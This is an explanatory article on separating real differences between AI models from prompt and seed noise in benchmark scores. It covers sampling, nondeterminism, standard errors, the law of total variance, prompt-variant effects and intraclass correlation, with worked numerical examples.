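# Telling a real difference between AI models from prompt and seed noise in benchmark scores

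## Why does a benchmark score change when the model does not?

A benchmark is a set of questions that researchers give an AI model to measure what it can do. Some benchmarks test school mathematics or graduate-level science, and others test whether the model can write or repair code. Each question is marked separately. In the simplest case, a right answer gets 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, and the model's score is the average of its marks, usually written as a percentage. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and readers compare them to decide which of two models is better.

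Suppose model A answers 64 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly and model B answers 60. The gap, meaning A's mean score minus B's, is 4 percentage points, but B might come out ahead if someone ran the same test on the same models again. A language model's outputs vary for several reasons at once, as *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026) explains, but evaluation software often treats the model as a fixed function that returns one output for each input. Whether the 4-point gap reflects a real difference between the models depends on how much their outputs vary and why.

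### How a model draws an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher number means the token fits the preceding text better. A formula called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. Separate software called the decoder then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

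Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, worked through a small case. A customer-support model has four candidates for its next token: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their raw numbers are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax gives candidate $i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

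where $z_i$ is the raw number and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1 the four probabilities come to about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. A decoder that samples takes a random number between 0 and 1 and checks where it falls. Anything below 0.637 selects the lookup, anything from there to 0.839 selects escalation, and so on up the scale. In roughly one run out of three, then, the model does something other than its likeliest action.

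Temperature controls how often that happens. With the same raw numbers, the lookup gets 87% of the probability at a temperature of 0.5 and only 45% at 2.

The random numbers come from an algorithm that generates a fixed sequence from a starting value, called the seed. If the seed and everything else stay the same, the decoder makes the same choices, but a new seed can change them. In discussions of benchmark noise, "seed" more loosely means the random draw that makes a model give different answers to an identical prompt, whether or not anyone can set it by hand. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. A long calculation may diverge at its second line and end in a different number, so a model can get the same question right in one run and wrong in the next.

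Researchers who train models also use a training seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), for instance, it sets some of the training run's starting values and the order of the training data. Changing this seed produces a different model, so it doesn't explain why one finished model gets different scores.

Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling noise, because the decoder then always picks the most likely token, but it can also change the expected score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, advised against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at temperature zero. For example, a model's chance of answering correctly might be spread evenly from one third to 100% across the questions on a true/false test. At temperature 1, its expected score is 67%. At temperature zero, it correctly answers every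 question where that chance exceeded one half, which is three quarters of them, so it scores 75%, or 8 points higher.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers either. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, a computer can get 0 for $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ but 0.1 for $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, at the AI company Thinking Machines, 2025) explains how this can change a model's answers. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. How busy the server is can therefore change the last digits of the number the model computes for each possible next token. When two tokens are nearly tied, those digits determine which one is chosen. In the article's test, a large open model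 received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the test was run with arithmetic that did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

Most evaluators use a model through a company's servers and cannot change the arithmetic. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore tells them in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to expect some variation at temperature zero and to run several trials per question.

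### What else moves the score

The prompt is the text the model receives, including the question, instructions, any worked examples and the layout of the answer options. An evaluator can word or format the same task in many ways, and each version is called a prompt variant. For example, the instruction may be "Choose the correct option" or "Reply with a single letter", and the options may be labelled with letters or numerals. Switching variants changes the model's output probabilities before decoding, so it can change an answer even when the same prompt always produces the same output.

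*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in model testing, distinguishes repeating an identical prompt, which tests whether the computation is repeatable, from rewording it, which tests whether the measurement is robust. Most benchmarks report a result for only one phrasing. *The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes keeping every rewording that preserves a problem's meaning and reporting the worst and best accuracy next to the usual figure. The problem persists in newer models. In the *Brittlebench* (2026) tests, small changes to the prompt still reordered rankings of leading models.

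Part of the prompt may change without the evaluator's knowledge. Many systems insert the current date into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at temperature zero on each day of one week. Two runs on the same day always gave the same score, but the score on a set of graduate-level science questions moved by up to 4 points over the week, which equals the gap between A and B.

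The same team compared how much several factors affected the score of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They measured each effect as the standard deviation (a measure of spread, defined below) of the accuracy divided by its mean. This was 0.78% each for the date and the wording of the system prompt, 0.75% for the order of the answer options, 0.61% for batch size, 0.52% for numerical precision and 0.48% for the type of graphics processor. The ranking may not carry over to tasks with long answers, because the figures are close together and each answer on this test is read from a single token.

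A score also depends on which questions the benchmark includes. The 100 items on a benchmark are a selection from all the items its makers could have written, and another equally fair selection would give a different score. Miller treats the items as a random draw from a large imaginary pool and defines the skill of interest as the average score over that pool. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to his paper, calls the effect of this selection the "luck of the draw". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider pool of similar ones. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence on generalized accuracy remains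 inconclusive.

Repeating the test does not reveal this kind of noise, because every rerun uses the same questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, reports that its scores barely changed between seeds, but warns that this stability is no basis for judging whether two models differ.

Hardware and software also change scores, and some of these changes are not random. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares six programs that run the same models. The programs' scores on school mathematics differed by almost as much with random sampling as without it. An evaluator who stays with one program gets the same shift in every rerun, so averaging does not remove it. Scores vary even more for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools, because a web page may change between runs or a command may time out. Most papers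 on agents still report a single run per task, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026).

"Prompt and seed noise" here means score changes caused by sampling the model's answers again or by changing the prompt, including the date in it. Rounding differences that vary with server load count as seed noise, because someone who sends an identical prompt twice cannot tell them apart from the effects of resampling. The term excludes the choice of questions, although that choice adds uncertainty when the score is used to measure a broader skill. It also excludes lasting differences in software and hardware, which an evaluator has to hold fixed and report.

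### Is 64 better than 60?

A few statistical terms are enough for a first answer. Model B has 60 marks of 1 and 40 marks of 0, so its mean is 0.60. The variance measures how spread out the marks are: it is the average squared distance from the mean. Sixty of B's marks lie 0.4 above the mean and forty lie 0.6 below it, which gives

$$0.60 \times 0.4^2 + 0.40 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24.$$

The square root of the variance, here 0.49, is the standard deviation.

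That number describes single marks, and a single mark is very uncertain. The average of 100 marks is much steadier. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate such as a mean score, and it tells how far the score would typically move if someone repeated the whole test with fresh questions from the same pool and fresh answers. For marks of 0 and 1 the usual formula is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

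with $p$ the score and $N$ the number of questions. B's standard error is 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points, and A's is 4.8.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If many evaluators built intervals this way from independent tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. A's interval goes from 54.6% to 73.4%, and B's goes from 50.4% to 69.6%.

To compare the models, the gap needs a standard error of its own. When the two scores come from separate draws of questions, their variances add:

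$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{4.9^2 + 4.8^2} \approx 6.9 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval for the gap therefore stretches from 9.4 points in B's favour to 17.4 points in A's.

The significance level is the rate of false alarms that an evaluator will accept, usually 5%. At that level, a gap on this benchmark must exceed 13.4 points to count as significant, and two equally good models should produce a gap that large in only 5 tests out of 100. A 4-point gap is much smaller, and two equally good models with scores in this range would show a gap of at least 4 points, in either direction, in about 56% of such tests.

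This result does not show that A and B are equal. It is compatible with a large advantage for A or a modest one for B, because 100 questions are too few for this test to settle whether the models differ. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and evaluators commonly aim for 80%. If A's true score were 4 points higher than B's, this test would reach significance only about 9% of the time.

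This calculation has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that the score's sampling error follows a normal curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation gives inadequate error bars on small benchmarks. The problem is slight for scores near 60% on 100 questions but much worse for scores near 0% or 100%. A model that answers all 100 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, even though it could still get a new question wrong. Second, the formula for the gap doesn't account for A and B answering the same questions. A paired comparison, which takes the difference on each question before averaging, usually has a smaller standard error.

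With one answer per question, the 4.9 points combine noise from the choice of questions with noise from the seed, and the score alone isn't enough to tell how much comes from each. The law of total variance, a standard rule of probability, can separate the two when the model answers each question more than once. The 4.9 points don't include prompt noise, because all 100 questions used the same prompt variant.

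### Three quantities to keep apart

Within-model variance is all the variation in scores when the model is held fixed, whether it comes from the seed, the prompt or the questions. Between-model variance is the variance of true mean scores across a stated set of models, so adding a very weak model to the set changes it. The standard error of 6.9 points measures the uncertainty in the gap between A and B, and applies only to that pair on that test.

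If a leaderboard has twenty models with true scores from 20% to 90%, its between-model variance is large, and even a 100-question test will separate the top of the list from the bottom. But if A and B were on that leaderboard, the standard error of the gap between them would still be 6.9 points.

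## How does the law of total variance split the noise in one model's score?

The standard error of 4.9 points for a score of 60% on 100 questions combines noise from the choice of questions with noise from the seed. To separate them, we can treat a single mark $Y$ as the result of two draws. The first draws a question $X$ from the pool, and the second draws the model's answer to it.

On any one question the model has some chance of answering correctly. That chance is also its expected mark there, and statisticians write it $E[Y\mid X]$, the expectation of $Y$ given $X$. The marks on that question have a variance too, $\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)$. The law of total variance connects both to the overall variance of the marks:

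$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]$$

The first term on the right, the question variance, measures how much the expected mark differs from question to question. It is zero for a model with the same chance of a correct answer on every question, and large for one that nearly always gets some questions right and others wrong. The other term, the seed variance, is the average over questions of the variance that remains on a fixed question. It comes only from the seed as long as the prompt and the software stay the same.

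Papers use different names for the two parts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data variance and prediction variance, and their sum the total variance. Miller calls them the variance of the conditional mean and the mean conditional variance. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, call them "between-prompt" and "within-prompt" variance. These last terms are easy to misread because "prompt" here means a question, so within-prompt variance is seed variance and doesn't include the effect of rewording.

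### Why the two parts add up

The proof needs only the fact that a variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. On one fixed question, this gives

$$E[Y^2\mid X] = \mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X) + \big(E[Y\mid X]\big)^2.$$

Now average both sides over all questions, and subtract $(E[Y])^2$ from each:

$$E[Y^2] - (E[Y])^2 = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] + E\big[(E[Y\mid X])^2\big] - (E[Y])^2.$$

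The left side is $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. On the right, $E[Y]$ is the mean of the expected marks $E[Y\mid X]$, so the last two terms are the variance of the expected marks, $\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid X])$, written as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This completes the proof.

The law holds for any scores with finite variance, whether questions are marked 0 or 1 or given partial credit. The scores don't have to be normally distributed, and the benchmark can be small. $X$ can also be the model instead of the question, in which case the same formula separates within-model from between-model variance.

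### Model A, question by question

Model A scored 64 in its one run. Suppose we could see that its true chance of a correct answer is 100% on 40 of the 100 questions, 50% on another 40, and 0% on the remaining 20. Its expected score is then 60, and the run was mildly lucky because the model got 24 of the 40 uncertain questions right instead of 20.

The expected marks are 1, 0.5 and 0, which lie 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 away from the mean of 0.60. The question variance is therefore

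$$0.40 \times 0.4^2 + 0.40 \times 0.1^2 + 0.20 \times 0.6^2 = 0.14.$$

If a model has probability $p$ of getting a question right, its mark on that question has variance $p(1-p)$. This is zero on the 60 questions where A always gets the same mark and 0.25 on the 40 where it is right half the time, so the seed variance is $0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.10$. Adding the prompt variance of 0.14 gives 0.24, which matches the usual formula for a score of 60%, $0.60 \times 0.40$.

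Dividing each variance by the 100 questions and taking the square root converts it to points on the score. The total variance gives 4.9 points. The seed variance alone gives 3.2 points, which is how far A's score typically moves when someone reruns the same 100 questions. The question variance alone gives 3.7 points, which is the uncertainty about A's skill that would remain even if A answered each question infinitely many times. (The 3.2 and 3.7 don't sum to 4.9 because only the variances add.) An evaluator who reran the benchmark and reported 3.2 points as the error bar would understate the uncertainty about A's skill by about a third.

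When marks are either 0 or 1, the total variance depends only on the mean, so models that behave very differently can have the same total variance. The table compares A with two extreme models that also have an expected score of 60%.

| Chance of a right answer | Question variance | Seed variance | Standard error, one answer each | Spread between reruns | Floor after endless repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
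| Model A: 40 questions always, 40 half the time, 20 never | 0.14 | 0.10 | 4.9 points | 3.2 points | 3.7 points |
| 60 questions always, 40 never | 0.24 | 0 | 4.9 points | 0 | 4.9 points |
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.24 | 4.9 points | 4.9 points | 0 |

You can't tell these models apart from a single run. The same thing happens to a lesser degree on real tasks. NIST's *New Report* describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. In one, models solve word problems about small tables of data, and in the other, they judge whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered the same question more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, but their results varied more from question to question. An evaluator with a limited budget would gain more from repeated answers on the logic task.

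### What repeated answers can remove

Miller writes the score on question $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the expected score on that question and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random part that averages zero. If the evaluator draws the questions independently, the variance of the mean over $N$ questions is the sum of the two parts divided by $N$. When the model answers each question $K$ times and the evaluator averages the answers, the random part shrinks and the formula becomes

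$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_Q^2 + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{K}\right)$$

with $\sigma_Q^2$ for the question variance and $\sigma_S^2$ for the seed variance. Only the seed part has $K$ under it, so repeated answers leave the question part unchanged.

For model A, the standard error falls from 4.9 points with one answer per question to 4.4 with two, 4.0 with five and 3.9 with ten. More answers per question can never bring it below 3.7. Asking A 200 questions once each, which takes as many answers as asking 100 questions twice, would bring it to 3.5.

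Repeated answers help more when seed variance makes up a larger share of the total. Miller gives the example of a benchmark where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The question variance $\sigma_Q^2$ is then 1/12 and the seed variance $\sigma_S^2$ is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance of the score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. He advises against adding more answers once $\sigma_S^2/K$ is small compared with $\sigma_Q^2$.

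In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, five times under each of two prompts, and used the site's own judge to mark the programs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its runs under the longer prompt, close to model A's 60%, but its question variance was 0.188 and its seed variance only 0.055. Unlimited repeats would reduce its standard error from 5.0 points to 4.4. For the median model, repetition could narrow the interval by at most 14%. The limit for the most seed-sensitive model, Gemini 3 Flash, was 23%, about the same as for A. The gains are limited because, averaged over the models, about 80% of the problems came out the same way in all five runs.

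Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They drew 50 answers per question from four small and mid-sized open models. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with 756 questions, Ministral 8B scored about 51% with a standard error of 0.9 points. With one answer per question, the standard error would have been 1.8 points. Halving the standard error means removing three quarters of the variance, so most of the noise in a single run came from the seed. The two studies used different tasks, models and temperatures (0.3 for the programming problems and 0.7 for MuSR), so an evaluator can't assume that either split applies to another benchmark.

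Lowering the temperature can turn seed variance into question variance, as well as shift the expected score. Suppose that at temperature zero A always gives a right answer to 20 of its 40 uncertain questions and a wrong answer to the other 20. Its expected score is still 60, and its reruns now agree perfectly. But the question variance has risen from 0.14 to 0.24, and the floor from 3.7 points to 4.9. Noise that repeats could have removed is now part of the floor, which they can't lower. In Miller's example with evenly spread chances, the same change triples the question variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found this shift in practice when comparing pairs of models on the code-reasoning benchmark CRUXEval. Question noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and seed noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

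On multiple-choice tests where the model answers with a single token, a better way to remove seed variance is to score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This gives $x_i$ directly, without sampling. It doesn't work when the model has to reason in text before answering, because the probability of the final token then depends on the reasoning sampled before it.

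Repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence of A's skill, because they share that question's difficulty. Five runs of 100 questions produce 500 marks, and treating these as independent in the usual formula would give A a standard error of 2.2 points, when the correct figure is 4.0. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling answers this way on their programming problems made intervals about half as wide as they should have been.

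The analysis so far takes the wider pool of questions as the target, but sometimes only the questions on the test matter. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published question list. For such a target, the question variance only describes how difficulty varies and doesn't count as error, so the variance of the score is $\sigma_S^2/(NK)$. A's standard error after five runs would be 1.4 points. The pooled figure of 2.2 would be too large, so the pooled formula is wrong for either target.

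### Estimating the parts from a table of answers

An evaluator can't observe a model's true chances directly, so they have to estimate both variances from results. The data form a table with $N$ rows, one per question, and $K$ columns, one per answer. Let $y_{ij}$ be the mark for answer $j$ to question $i$, and $\hat{p}_i$ the average of row $i$.

The seed variance comes from the spread inside the rows:

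$$\hat{\sigma}_S^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K} (y_{ij} - \hat{p}_i)^2$$

For marks of 0 and 1, each row's contribution simplifies to $\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i)$. Dividing by $K$ instead of $K-1$ would make the estimate too small, because the marks in a row lie closer to their own average than to the true chance.

It would seem natural to estimate the question variance by the variance of the row averages. But a row average still contains seed noise when $K$ is small. The law of total variance, applied to the row averages instead of single marks, shows how much: their variance is $\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_S^2/K$. The evaluator therefore has to subtract the excess:

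$$\hat{\sigma}_Q^2 = s^2(\hat{p}) - \frac{\hat{\sigma}_S^2}{K}$$

where $s^2(\hat{p})$ is the variance of the row averages.

Model A answers each question twice. In a typical table, 40 rows are right twice because A always answers those questions correctly, and 20 are wrong twice because it never does. Of the 40 uncertain questions, about 10 are right twice, 10 are wrong twice, and 20 are right once. That makes 50 rows with an average of 1, 20 with 0.5 and 30 with 0. The variance of these averages is 0.19, well above the true value of 0.14. Each of the 20 split rows has a variance of 0.5 (with the divisor $K-1=1$), and the others have zero, so the estimated seed variance is $0.20 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. Subtracting half of this from 0.19 gives the true value of 0.14.

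Without the corrections, the evaluator would have found a question variance of 0.19 and a seed variance of 0.05. These also add up to 0.24, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake. Adding questions wouldn't fix it either, because the uncorrected estimate of question variance would just get closer to 0.19.

The correction matters most when the question variance is small next to the seed variance, as it often is for the difference between two similar models. Suppose that difference has a question variance of 0.05 and a seed variance of 0.20. With five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate of the question variance is too high by 0.04, an error of 80%. Wang tested the correction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by comparing estimates from five answers per question and model with reference values from 1,000. Even with 2,000 resampled questions, the uncorrected question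 variance of the difference was about 70% off, and the correction reduced the error to an acceptable level. The variance function in Wang's formulas divides by $K$, and a separate term corrects for this, so code that uses those formulas with a function that divides by $K-1$ would correct twice.

An evaluator can also count the seed noise twice by treating the variance of the row averages as the question part alone and adding the seed part to it. That variance already contains $\sigma_S^2/K$, so dividing it by $N$ gives the full variance of the score, and adding the seed part again makes the error bar too wide. Zhang and colleagues use the uncorrected variance in their formula in this way. With 50 answers per question the effect is negligible, but for model A with two answers it would inflate the standard error by about 6%.

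Subtraction can produce a negative estimate when the true question variance is close to zero. A variance can't be negative, so this usually means there are too few data to distinguish it from zero. Zhou and colleagues got no negative estimates in their full results. They also found that two runs were enough to separate the parts on their benchmark, though not to measure them precisely. One run is not enough because the spread within a row can't be estimated from a single mark.

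Many evaluators instead estimate seed noise by running the whole benchmark several times and taking the standard deviation of the final scores. This targets the right quantity, the spread between reruns, but discards most of the data. A variance estimated from only five runs is very rough. For model A, whose true spread is 3.2 points, the estimate from five runs would range from about 1.1 to 5.3 points in 95% of attempts. The table of individual answers has 100 rows, each giving a separate estimate of the variance on one question, and the errors in these estimates largely cancel.

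Wang compared the two methods by simulation, with 100 questions, five answers each, and every mark a fair coin flip. Over 10,000 repetitions, the variance of the whole-run estimate was about 500 times that of the question-level estimate. The typical error was roughly 70% for the whole-run estimate and 3% for the question-level one. A factor of 100 comes from the number of questions. The remaining factor of five is specific to fair coins, whose marks always lie exactly 0.5 from their mean, so the question-level method would have a smaller advantage with other models.

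Unlike the whole-run method, the question-level method assumes that the luck on one question is independent of the luck on the next. Fresh sampling satisfies this assumption, but a change that affects a whole run, such as a new date in the system prompt or an update on the company's servers, violates it. Such a change moves many marks together, so the spread between whole runs exceeds the spread predicted from the rows. Computing both is worthwhile, even if five runs can only reveal a large discrepancy.

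### A third part for the prompt

So far the prompt has stayed fixed. If the evaluator also varies the wording, the law can split the variance further. The appendix of *Brittlebench* does this by applying it twice. Let $D$ be the question, $P$ the prompt variant and $R$ the run. Conditioning on the question and the prompt together separates the seed variance from everything else:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid D,P]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid D,P)\big].$$

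The first term is the variance of the model's chances over all combinations of question and prompt. Conditioning that term on the question alone splits it again, and the result has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{question}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid D,P]\mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid D,P)\big]}_{\text{seed}}$$

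The question part now measures how much the model's chance of a correct answer, averaged over prompts, varies between questions. The prompt part measures how much the chance on one question changes with the prompt's wording. The seed part is the variance that remains when the question and prompt are both fixed.

Suppose model A's chance of one half on each of its 40 uncertain questions is an average over many wordings. If the chance is one half under every wording, the three parts are 0.14, 0 and 0.10. If A is always right under half of the wordings and always wrong under the rest, they are 0.14, 0.10 and 0. If A's chance is 80% under half of the wordings and 20% under the others, the first part is still 0.14, the prompt part is $0.40 \times 0.3^2 = 0.036$ and the seed part is $0.40 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.064$.

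If the evaluator draws several wordings for each question and collects one answer to each wording, every answer to an uncertain question has an independent one-half chance of being right in all three cases. No calculation on these results can therefore recover the split between prompt and seed noise. Collecting a second answer to the same wording reveals it. The two answers agree half the time if only the seed matters, always if only the prompt matters, and 68% of the time in the mixed case.

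*Brittlebench* used one run per question and prompt variant, so its prompt part includes any seed variance, and the paper presents it as an upper bound on the effect of the prompt. It assumes that run-to-run variation is negligible when decoding is close to deterministic. This is reasonable for the models run locally but less certain for those run on a company's servers, where even temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. An evaluator needs at least two answers per question and prompt variant to estimate the two parts separately. The spread within each combination gives the seed variance. The prompt part is the variance of the combination averages across wordings, minus $\sigma_S^2/K$, which is the small-$K$ correction applied one level up.

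A further distinction matters for the error bar of a score. A wording can help on some questions and hurt on others, or it can raise or lower the whole benchmark, and the three-part split puts both effects into one number. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, keeps them apart. Without the terms for temperature and for models that act as judges, and with every question asked under the same $V$ prompt variants, the variance of the mean score is

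$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{shift}}^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{mixed}}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{NVK}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{shift}}^2$ is the variance of the shift that a wording causes on all questions together, and $\sigma_{\text{mixed}}^2$ covers the effects that differ from question to question.

In the earlier example, A's chance on its uncertain questions is 80% under half of the wordings and 20% under the others. If a different half helps on each question, the effects nearly cancel within any one wording, and the choice of prompt moves A's score by only about 1.9 points. If the same half helps on all 40 questions, A's expected score is 72% under a good wording and 48% under a bad one, a standard deviation of 12 points. The prompt part is 0.036 in both cases. When the same half helps on every question, adding questions to the benchmark would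 barely reduce the 12 points, because $\sigma_{\text{shift}}^2$ is divided only by the number of prompt variants.

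## What does the share of variance between models say about one pair?

To apply the law of total variance to several models at once, let the first draw pick a model $M$ from a list instead of a question. The second draw runs that model and records a score $Y$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid M]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the between-model variance, $\sigma_B^2$, and the second is the within-model variance averaged over the models, $\sigma_W^2$. Dividing the between-model variance by the total gives the intraclass correlation:

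$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2}$$

$\rho$ is 0 when every model on the list has the same true score, and 1 when the models differ and reruns never change a score. It is called a correlation because it is also the correlation between two runs of the same randomly chosen model.

Papers often report $\rho$ as the share of variance that the choice of model explains. This share depends on which other models are compared, and it doesn't depend on how many runs the evaluator made. A large share therefore doesn't imply that model A beats model B, nor does a small one imply that they are about equally good.

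### Estimating the share from repeated runs

Suppose five models each take the same 100-question benchmark five times, with the same prompt, and their average scores are 56, 58, 60, 62 and 64. Each model's scores have a standard deviation of 3.2 points across reruns, the same as model A's, which is a variance of about 10. This within-model variance comes entirely from the seed, because nothing else changes between runs.

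The variance of the five averages is also 10 (the squared distances from 60 add up to 40, and dividing by 4, one less than the number of models, gives 10). Like the row averages in the table of answers, these averages contain run noise, so the evaluator subtracts $\sigma_W^2/K = 10/5 = 2$. This leaves a between-model variance of 8 and a share of $8/18$, or 44%.

The correction matters most when each model has only one run. With this much noise, the highest and lowest scores of five equally good models would still differ by about 7 points on average. A reader who saw only those scores could easily conclude that some of the models were better than others.

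The F test checks whether the averages differ by more than run noise would produce. It divides $K$ times the variance of the averages by the within-model variance:

$$F = \frac{K\, s^2(\text{averages})}{\hat{\sigma}_W^2} = \frac{5 \times 10}{10} = 5$$

If all the models had the same true score, the top and bottom of this fraction would both estimate the run noise, and $F$ would be close to 1. For five models with five runs each, chance alone pushes $F$ above 2.87 in only 5% of tests, provided the run scores are roughly normal and equally noisy. The evaluator can therefore reject the idea that all five models are equally good on these questions. The share of variance between models can also be calculated from $F$, as $(F-1)/(F-1+K) = 4/9$.

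But a significant $F$ doesn't show which models differ. The gap between any two of these averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 10/5} = 2$ points. The models at 56 and 64 are four standard errors apart, which is clear evidence of a difference. The models at 62 and 64 are one standard error apart, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

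Some papers use the term "intraclass correlation" for a different quantity. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) groups the answers by question instead of by model, so its figure is one agent's question variance divided by that agent's total variance. For model A that is $0.14/0.24$, or 58%. Zhou and colleagues calculated the same ratio on their programming problems and found values of 0.59 to 0.95. These figures describe how consistently one model answers each question and give no information about the gap between two models.

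Mustahsan and colleagues advise developers to trust an accuracy gain from replacing one part of an agent system only if the intraclass correlation rises too. But a real gain can lower it. Suppose a new version of model A correctly answers, half the time, each of the 20 questions that the old version always failed, and nothing else changes. The expected score rises from 60 to 70. Question variance falls to 0.06 and seed variance rises to 0.15, so the intraclass correlation drops from 58% to 29%.

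### With only two models on the list

If two models have a true gap of $D$, each lies $D/2$ from their midpoint, so the between-model variance is $(D/2)^2$. A gap of 4 points gives a variance of 4. Software that divides by the number of models minus one gives $D^2/2$, which is twice as much. The share of variance for a pair is therefore just the size of the gap relative to the noise, on a scale from 0 to 1.

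The F test for two models is also a familiar test in another form. The $t$ statistic is the observed gap divided by its standard error, $t = \hat{D}/\sqrt{2\hat{\sigma}_W^2/K}$. The variance of two averages is $\hat{D}^2/2$, so

$$F = \frac{K\,\hat{D}^2/2}{\hat{\sigma}_W^2} = t^2.$$

Apart from estimation error, the share and the test are related by

$$t^2 = 2K\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The number of runs affects $t$ but not the share $\rho$. As runs are added, the estimate of $\rho$ becomes more precise, while $t$ keeps growing for any true gap, however small.

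The share of variance between models can be high even when single runs often rank a pair wrongly. If twenty models have true scores spaced one point apart, the standard deviation of those scores is about 6 points. If run noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the share is $36/(36+4) = 90\%$. One run of each model is enough to separate the top model from the bottom one, which is 19 points lower. For two neighbours, however, the gap from single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the weaker model scores higher in about 36% of tests. Detecting their 1-point gap with 80% probability would take about 63 runs of each model.

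Removing the other eighteen models lowers the spread of true scores to 0.5 points and the share of variance between models to $0.25/4.25$, or 6%. The two remaining models have not changed, so 63 runs of each would still be enough to detect their 1-point gap with 80% probability. With 100 runs each, the standard error of the gap falls to 0.28 points, and a 1-point gap is about 3.5 standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large less than once in 2,000 tests.

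The share also depends on what counts as one score. Suppose A and B have a true gap of 4 points, near 62% accuracy. If each score is the mark for a single answer, 0 or 1, its variance is about 0.236, and the between-model variance is $0.02^2 = 0.0004$. The choice of model then explains only about 0.2% of the variance, even though a user who picks A gets four more right answers in every hundred. If each score is a full run of 100 questions with A's seed noise, the share is 29%. With 10,000 similar questions per run, it would be 98%.

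### A measured split on a creative task

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured such shares for 12 models. They asked each model to list uses for a plastic bottle, 100 times under each of 10 prompts, which gave 12,000 responses. An automated scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and the team averaged the ratings over each response. They also counted the ideas in each response, a measure psychologists call fluency.

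| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
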